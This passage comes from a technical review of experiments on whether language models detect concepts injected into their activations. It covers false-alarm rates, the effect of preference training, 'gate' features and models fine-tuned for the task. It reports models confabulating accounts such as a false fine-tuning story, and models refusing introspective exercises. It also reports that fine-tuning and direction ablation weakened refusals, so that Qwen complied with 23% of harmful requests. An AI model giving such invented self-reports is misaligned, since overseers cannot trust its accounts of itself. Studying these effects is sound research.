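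The researchers also injected concepts while asking ordinary control questions. On questions with obvious answers, injection changed the chance of yes by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence because, as explained earlier, a large change in the logits may barely affect the probability of a confident answer. Questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better comparison because the model is less sure of them. Injection changed the chance of yes on these by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, the change was larger on these questions than on the detection question, but not with the document about AI introspection, where the detection question changed by 39.1 points.

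The loss of certainty described in *Introspection or entropy* also explains these results poorly. With the document, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, which removes over 90% of the logit difference between "yes" and "no". Removing the same share without the document would have raised the probability from 0.2% to nearly 40%, but injection raised it only to 0.3%.

Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors had little effect. Across 16 combinations of wording and document, they raised the chance of a yes answer by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The largest increase from random vectors was 10.9 points, again with the poetic text.

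### Changing what the model is told was done to it

*Latent Introspection* also varied how the prompt described the intervention, while keeping the injection itself the same. One version falsely told Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, the permanent values a model learns in training, to favour a concept. Another said they had made a concept more salient, without saying how.

| What the prompt says the researchers did | Accuracy with no document | With the document on AI introspection | With the best other text |
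|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept into the activations (true) | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned the weights (false) | about 52% | 84% | 61% |
| Made a concept more salient, by unstated means | 68% | 72–84% | 84% |

With the document, the false description produced higher accuracy than the true one. When the question was whether the model detected fine-tuning, which was the false description, accuracy was 84%, meaning that the injection raised the chance of a yes by 68 percentage points. The model's answers clearly depended on the injection, but it answered yes to whichever explanation was in the prompt. No-injection trials alone can't reveal this error, since the model correctly answers no on most of them.

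The salience question is "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" It needs separate treatment because a model still influenced by an injected concept can correctly answer yes without knowing that anyone intervened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that the concept's ordinary effects could be enough to answer the question. They also suggest that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying internal states, which the vaguer question avoids. Both explanations are plausible, and their data don't distinguish between them.

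A fourth version used poetic language to ask whether anything was "echoing" for the model, and mentioned neither a researcher's intervention nor control trials. The model's internal predictions identified the concept best with this wording, at up to 1.66 bits. But the researchers note that identification was strongest where yes-or-no detection was at chance, so a prompt that helps a model identify a concept may not help it detect whether one was injected.

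### Details the prompt supplies

The fine-tuning result is relevant to the descriptions that models give after a correct "yes". Lindsey suspects that the prompt encourages models to invent these descriptions. With the "all caps" vector, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly mentioned loudness or shouting, but also called the thought overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. With some other vectors, the model claimed an emotional reaction.

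The standard prompt mentions injected thoughts, and the model often answers by describing something that comes from outside. Qwen readily reports fine-tuning, which suggests that such details could come from the prompt even when the detection itself depends on the injection.

In one answer under a "poetry" injection, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it couldn't tell an injection from a heightened sensitivity caused by knowing that one was possible. It compared this to judging whether a breeze is real while already thinking about wind. This is a fair description of the worry about demand characteristics, but it isn't evidence that the model had observed any such sensitivity, because a model could write the same thing from general knowledge about suggestion.

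Researchers could test the details directly by injecting the same vector with prompts that describe the injection differently, for example as a thought from outside, a change in temperature, or an echo. If the model's account of the experience changed with the description while its detection rate stayed the same, the account would come from the prompt. Any feature of the account that changed with the vector under every description would be a better candidate for a real report.

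### The same announcement in other models

*Latent Introspection* repeated the experiment on two larger models, and the document that had worked so well on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had very different effects.

For Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the true description was 55% without a document and 88.6% with the one about AI introspection. But every other text, including the meaningless filler, also raised this model's accuracy, to between 79% and 94%, so the content of the announcement can't be the main reason accuracy improved. An accuracy of 88.6% also requires a hit rate of at least 77%, which loss of certainty alone couldn't produce.

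Llama-3.3-70B did well without any document, with an accuracy of 75.2%. The document about AI introspection reduced this to 37.9%, because the model claimed an injection on 97% of trials that had none. These figures imply that it claimed one on about 73% of trials that did have an injection, so an injection made the model less likely to claim one. Much of this behaviour could be explained if injections made the model less certain of its answer. Without the document, an injection raised a low chance of yes to a little over one half, and with the document it lowered a very high chance towards one half.

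With the same page of text, one model's false-alarm rate stayed below 1% and another's was 97%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the models were trained differently, and training affects how readily a model denies having internal states.

Post-trained assistants have rarely made false claims of an injection when the prompt plainly describes a specific intervention, mentions control trials and asks a direct question. Models have made many more false claims when the prompt describes feelings vaguely, advises them to trust whatever stands out or asks for a story. Adding an argument that the model can introspect sharply improved detection in one model but nearly eliminated correct denials in another. Researchers who add such an argument to raise the hit rate therefore need to rerun the no-injection trials with the new text, separately for each model.

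## Why false-alarm rates differ between production and fine-tuned models

On the standard prompt, post-trained Gemma3-27B falsely reported an injection on none of the control trials, while its base model did so on 42.3%. Both models answered the same question with nothing added to their activations, so the difference must come from post-training. Post-training may have made Gemma better at telling injection trials from control trials, or it may have taught the model to deny having thoughts, which would keep false alarms at zero regardless of what the model can detect.

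### Claude models with different post-training

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, along with helpful-only variants and some base models. A production model and its helpful-only variant share a base model, so any difference between their false-alarm rates must come from post-training. In this table, a correct detection means that the model both claimed to detect an injected concept and named it.

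| Type of Claude model | False alarms | Correct detections compared with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Essentially none | Clearly higher for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, with lower scores for the others |
| Helpful-only | High for some models | Significantly higher for Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 |
| Base | Fairly high | Not higher for any model |

The three helpful-only variants in the table had higher hit rates than false-alarm rates, even though a hit required naming the injected concept correctly. Choosing the best layer and strength for each model may have inflated the hit rates, but a setting that did well by chance would also have had to produce the right word. These variants therefore probably detect some injections, even though their post-training discouraged refusals.

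Some production models may have raised no false alarms because they were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Lindsey found this reluctance in some older production models, and found that their helpful-only variants did better. A model that won't take part produces neither false alarms nor correct detections.

The helpful-only variants refused less often and had less honesty training, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the extra false alarms. Lindsey adds that differences among the post-trained models could come from pretraining, post-training or both. The tests predate the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover later Claude models.

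Large open models have roughly the same false-alarm rate as Opus 4.1, according to a reader's comment on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, so low rates aren't specific to Anthropic's training. The reader concedes that only repeating the experiments on Claude would settle what Anthropic's post-training contributes.

### Testing a model after each training stage

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the Gemma3-27B base model's hit rate stayed between 39.5% and 41.7% at injection strengths up to 4, just below its false-alarm rate.

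The prompt may explain why the base model answered yes so often. A base model continues text plausibly, and the prompt states that injections occur on half of the trials, so answering yes about half the time is a reasonable continuation. If this explanation is right, changing the stated rate to 20% should lower the base model's false-alarm rate considerably. The missing chat format is a less likely cause, because post-trained Gemma still raised no false alarms when given the same dialogue as plain text.

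The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released a version of the model from every stage of its training, so Macar and colleagues could test each stage. The developers first pretrained the model, then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. They next applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

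The base model had a high false-alarm rate. The rate was also high after supervised fine-tuning, when it exceeded the hit rate by 11.5 points. It first fell to about zero after DPO. The hit rate was then 9.8 points above the false-alarm rate, so it must have been about 10%.

DPO may well have lowered OLMo's hit rate too. If the false-alarm rate after supervised fine-tuning was above about 21%, the hit rate at that stage was above 10%. In that case, the model claimed fewer injections after DPO, but its claims became informative.

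### Preferring an answer and imitating one

To find out which part of DPO made the difference, Macar and colleagues trained copies of the supervised fine-tuned OLMo in different ways on 5,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from OLMo's ordinary training data and covered subjects such as maths, code and following instructions.

DPO uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each pair, it measures how much the log-probability of each answer has changed relative to that copy:

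loss = −log σ(β × [change for preferred answer − change for rejected answer])

Training lowers this loss. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in log-probability count. At the start neither answer's log-probability has changed, so σ is one half and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowering the rejected answer's by 3 reduces the loss to 0.47. Leaving the preferred answer's unchanged and lowering the rejected answer's by 5 gives the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning has no term for a rejected answer, so it can only make the example answer more likely.

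| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate (points) | Claimed detection and named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the reference copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with preferred and rejected labels shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
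| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Imitating them while staying close to the reference copy | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |

Training the model to imitate answers barely changed the gap, whichever answers it imitated. Training that compared the answers made the gap positive, with or without the reference copy. The comparison also had to be consistent, because shuffling the labels removed the benefit and reversing them made the gap more negative. Supervised fine-tuning wasn't needed first, since applying DPO directly to the OLMo base model produced a gap of +8.4 points.

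Macar and colleagues say they didn't identify how post-training produces this change. One plausible explanation is that imitating good answers does little to reduce invented claims such as "Yes, I detect a thought about apples", which are fluent and fit the conversation. Preference pairs contain many rejected answers that are fluent but wrong or unhelpful, and lowering the probability of those answers may make a model less likely to make a claim just because it is fluent. The table gives only the gap between the two rates, so we can't tell whether the runs with positive gaps had fewer false alarms, more hits or both.

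The subject of the pairs mattered little. Leaving out the safety data reduced the gap only from 14.4 to 11.5 points, and multilingual data alone produced a gap of 14.9. Safety data alone gave the smallest gap, 3.8 points with a margin of 2.7. Examples of an assistant denying that it has thoughts would presumably be mostly in the safety data. If the change depended on those examples, leaving out the safety data should have reduced the gap much more, and safety data alone should have produced a large gap.

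DPO doesn't explain the full gap in Gemma. The best DPO run on the Gemma base model produced a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's post-trained version. The result also depended on β, and for OLMo, using a β of 0.5 instead of 0.1 eliminated the gap.

### Features that hold a default "no"

Macar and colleagues then looked for the parts of post-trained Gemma3-27B that produce its "no". They used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into many features, each responding to a recognisable pattern in text. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the answer towards "no" over "yes", and called the top 200 "gates". In ordinary text, many gates respond just before a "no", as in "I can't say no" or the answer to a question.

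The top-ranked gate, at layer 45, is most active when nothing is injected. Its activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger, and it also falls when the researchers subtract the vector instead of adding it. If Claude has similar features, this would explain why Lindsey found that subtracting vectors worked about as well as adding them.

Features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call "evidence carriers", reduce the activity of the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these features, most of them just after the injection layer. Some respond to particular subjects, such as astronomy when the injected concept is "constellations", while others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal writing. Each has a small effect, but when the researchers cancelled all the evidence carriers' responses to an injection, the top gate's activity roughly doubled.

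Two experiments tested whether the gates affect the answer. In the first, the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal levels, and detection claims fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the second, they injected nothing and set the gates to the levels they have during an injection. The model then claimed detection on up to 25.1% of trials. The default "no" therefore helps keep Gemma's false-alarm rate at zero. Neither experiment had much effect when run on the 200 features that most strongly favour "yes", so Gemma seems to claim detection mainly because its default "no" has weakened.

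The gate pattern is much weaker in the base model, which fits its high false-alarm rate. But the researchers used transcoders trained on the post-trained model, and these may describe the base model less accurately. They also ran a test that doesn't use transcoders, in which they replaced the output of whole layer components. In the post-trained model, the component at layer 45 had the largest effect on detection. No component had a clear effect in the base model, but little effect would be expected in a model that doesn't distinguish injection trials from controls.

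These results don't settle whether the mechanism is specific to reports about injected thoughts. The gates activate on ordinary negation in text. A feature that supports "no" in general, and weakens under any large disturbance, could also produce the loss of certainty that *Introspection or entropy* describes. Measuring the same gates while the model answers "Is the Earth flat?" under injection would help. If they weakened just as much, the mechanism would be general.

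### Three reasons for a low rate

Post-training could lower the false-alarm rate in at least three ways, which should affect hits differently.

| What the model may have learned | Expected effect on the two rates | Expected effect of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| To deny having inner states | Hits and false alarms both fall | Both rise, with the same sensitivity |
| Not to claim things without evidence | False alarms fall much more than hits | False alarms rise much more than hits |
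| To tell injections from ordinary states | Hits rise relative to false alarms | The two rates move closer together |

All three could be true of the same model. An honest model also needs some evidence, since one that couldn't detect injections would have to answer no every time.

Post-training must have made Gemma's answers depend on the injection, as well as making the model deny injections more often. The base model's d′ is about −0.07, so its answers contain almost no information about whether there was an injection. If post-training had only made that model more cautious, its hit rate would have fallen to zero along with its false-alarm rate, but the hit rate stayed at about 38%.

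That dependence could still be shallow. A base model that says yes 42% of the time is already close to evenly split, so disturbing it hardly changes its answers. A post-trained model gives "no" a probability close to 1, so anything that lowers that probability will produce some yeses. Post-training could therefore create a gap between hits and false alarms just by making "no" very likely, without teaching the model anything about its own states.

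In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the model raised no false alarms in 80 control trials, but it also never both claimed detection and named the concept in 400 injection trials. This is what denial without detection would look like. The control trials alone would have given a researcher no reason to think the model differed from Claude Opus 4.1. As noted earlier, though, Lederman and Mahowald did find detection in this model.

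### When refusals no longer hold the model back

Macar and colleagues suspected that post-trained models fail to report some real detections because they have learned to deny having thoughts. Weakening refusals in Gemma3-27B raised hits from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3% at injection strength 2. The learned-denial explanation predicts that both rates would rise. Hits rose far more than false alarms, which is the opposite of what one would expect if weakening refusals had mainly made the model less honest.

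A large gain in sensitivity is much less clear from d′ than from the wider gap between the two rates. After the change, d′ is about 1.81, but its value before the change depends on the number of control trials because there were no false alarms.

| Control trials behind the 0% | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.81 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The paper doesn't state how many control trials it used for these rates. Neither 7.3% nor the base model's 42.3% can come from exactly 100 or 500 trials, but both fit 300 or 1,000. Sensitivity would have risen slightly if there were 300 trials and fallen if there were 1,000.

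It's also possible that sensitivity didn't change. Under the equal-spread model, a d′ of 1.81 and a hit rate of 10.8% imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.12%, or one in 860 trials. At that rate, there would be a 70% chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 trials and a 31% chance of seeing none in 1,000. The results are therefore what one would expect if refusals only raised the threshold for saying yes.

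The choice of injection strength also makes the benefit look larger. Macar and colleagues compared the two versions at strength 2 because stronger injections made the altered model's answers incoherent. The unaltered model does better at strength 4, with 38.2% hits and no false alarms. At strength 2, the altered model's gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate is 45.7 points larger than the unaltered model's, but it is only 18.3 points larger than the unaltered model's gap at strength 4.

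A hit rate of 63.8% is still evidence that loss of certainty isn't the whole explanation, because loss of certainty alone can't raise the chance of a "yes" above 50%. The injections must also have pushed the model towards "yes" on many trials, though they might have done the same for other questions.

Refusals and the default "no" also appear to be separate. The gates behaved much the same in the altered model as in the original, and the refusal direction was almost at right angles to the direction that best separates detected from undetected concepts. Weakening refusals therefore seems to remove only one of at least two causes of the model's "no" answers.

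The researchers repeated the comparison on four more models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. At each model's best setting, the gap between hits and false alarms grew by between 14.6 points (OLMo-3.1-32B) and 58.2 points (Gemma3-27B). These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the best settings were picked from many, with only ten control trials each. For comparison, removing a random direction of matched size gave no improvement at most settings.

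### Training a model to affirm or deny inner states

If a learned habit of denial suppresses reports of injections, training a model out of that habit should restore some of those reports. Macar and colleagues tested this with DPO on five post-trained models, using about 1,000 preference pairs for each version and varying only their content.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Effect on detection |
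|---|---|---|
| Affirm having inner states | Deny having them | More hits in four of five models, false alarms near zero |
| Affirm something that plays the same role as a human feeling | Stress that an AI is unlike a human | More hits in all five models, false alarms near zero |
| Express surprise, awe or delight | Give competent answers in a flat tone | More hits, but far more false alarms |
| Sound tentative | Sound certain | No clear effect |

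The fifth version used random pairs from OLMo's ordinary data, to check whether further preference training of any kind would help. The two affirming versions gave the most consistent improvement across the models.

Teaching a model to say it has inner states didn't make it claim injections that never happened. A model can apparently learn that it has something to report and still answer "no" when nothing has been injected. However, a false-alarm rate can stay near zero and still rise enough, in relative terms, to make a "yes" much less reliable.

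The emotive version shows how easily training can raise the false-alarm rate above zero. Its training pairs taught a tone and included no instruction about injected thoughts. Gemma's successful reports already tend to sound excited, and one answer under a "chocolate" injection began with "Oh... oh wow." If a model learns to open this way, the opening may lead naturally to a yes, whether or not there was an injection. The first few words of its false alarms would show whether this happened.

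The tentative version provides only weak evidence about the honesty explanation. If general caution about making claims caused the low false-alarm rate, training the model to sound less certain might have lowered the hit rate. That training had no clear effect, but a model can hedge without being any more careful about what is true.

Here too, supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't reproduce the improvement, and the model often ended up claiming an injection whether or not there was one.

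### Models trained to detect injections

Macar and colleagues trained Gemma3-27B on the detection task itself. They trained only a bias vector, a single vector added at one layer on every trial, with or without an injection. The training set had 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts. Half contained an injection, and the correct answer was yes with the concept's name. The other half had no injection, and the correct answer was "No, I do not detect an injected thought."

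On 100 concepts outside the training set, the best bias vector raised the hit rate by 74.7 percentage points. The share of injection trials on which the model also named the concept rose by 54.7 points, and there were no false alarms. The vector points partly in a direction that favours "yes", and the top gate contributes much less to the answer when the vector is present. Gemma could therefore keep its false-alarm rate at zero without relying so heavily on that gate.

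The improvement didn't extend to another test of self-knowledge, in which Macar and colleagues asked Gemma whether it had written an earlier answer itself or someone else had inserted it. With the bias vector, the share of inserted answers it recognised fell from 36.3% to 16.1%, and the share of its own answers that it wrongly disowned fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Gemma had mostly become more likely to claim any answer as its own. Its d′ fell from 1.24 to 0.88, so the drop in wrongly disowned answers would be misleading if taken alone as a sign of improvement.

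Rivera fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on the whole task, which raised its hit rate from 1.2% to 95% and lowered its false-alarm rate on control trials from 6.7% to zero. Before training, the model usually refused, saying that as an AI language model it couldn't detect thoughts.

In the later version of the paper, Rivera and David Africa trained seven models. The best detected 95.5% of injections and had no false alarms in 125 ordinary control trials, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 2.9%. The training set included 3,000 conversations with an injection and 3,000 in which the right answer was a denial. They also trained the models to answer no when the injected vector was random. The models learned to answer "Did someone inject a concept?", so their denials on random vectors don't show that they failed to detect a disturbance.

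Training one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, also weakened its refusals. Without any injection, it complied with 23% of a sample of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Rivera and Africa note that even light fine-tuning often erodes safety training, and this is probably the main cause. But the result also fits the finding in Gemma that refusals and reports of injections work against each other, so part of the gain in detection might come from the loss of refusals. Training the model on the same amount of unrelated material could test this.

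### A zero that was part of the training

A false-alarm rate of zero is weaker evidence when a model was trained to answer "no" on control trials than when it never practised the task. Researchers test the trained models on new concepts, which makes the hit rate a fair test of whether the skill carries over. New concepts don't make the false-alarm rate a fairer test, because control trials have no injected concept.

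Rivera and Africa's main test question, "Do you detect any injected thoughts?", was also the most common question in their training data. The model had already learned to answer it with a denial when nothing was injected, so the absence of false alarms on that question mainly shows that the training worked.

Together, the hits and false alarms still show that the model is using its activations. It reads the same question on injection and control trials, so it couldn't say yes to 95% of injections and no to every control by memorising the text. The controls don't show whether it would also say no to a question it hadn't been trained on. Rivera's first model was trained on five wordings, and measuring its false-alarm rate on a sixth would be more informative than running another hundred trials with the first five.

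Rivera and Africa recorded a false-alarm rate of zero in their main result, but 100% in one check with injections at an early layer. The zero therefore depends on the injection setting as well as the question.

A false-alarm rate of zero from an ordinary production model doesn't have this weakness, as long as its developers didn't train it on such questions. OLMo's false alarms fell to about zero even though its preference data covered ordinary tasks. Outsiders can't inspect the post-training data for Claude and Gemma, so they can't rule out that it included examples of an assistant denying injected or intrusive thoughts.
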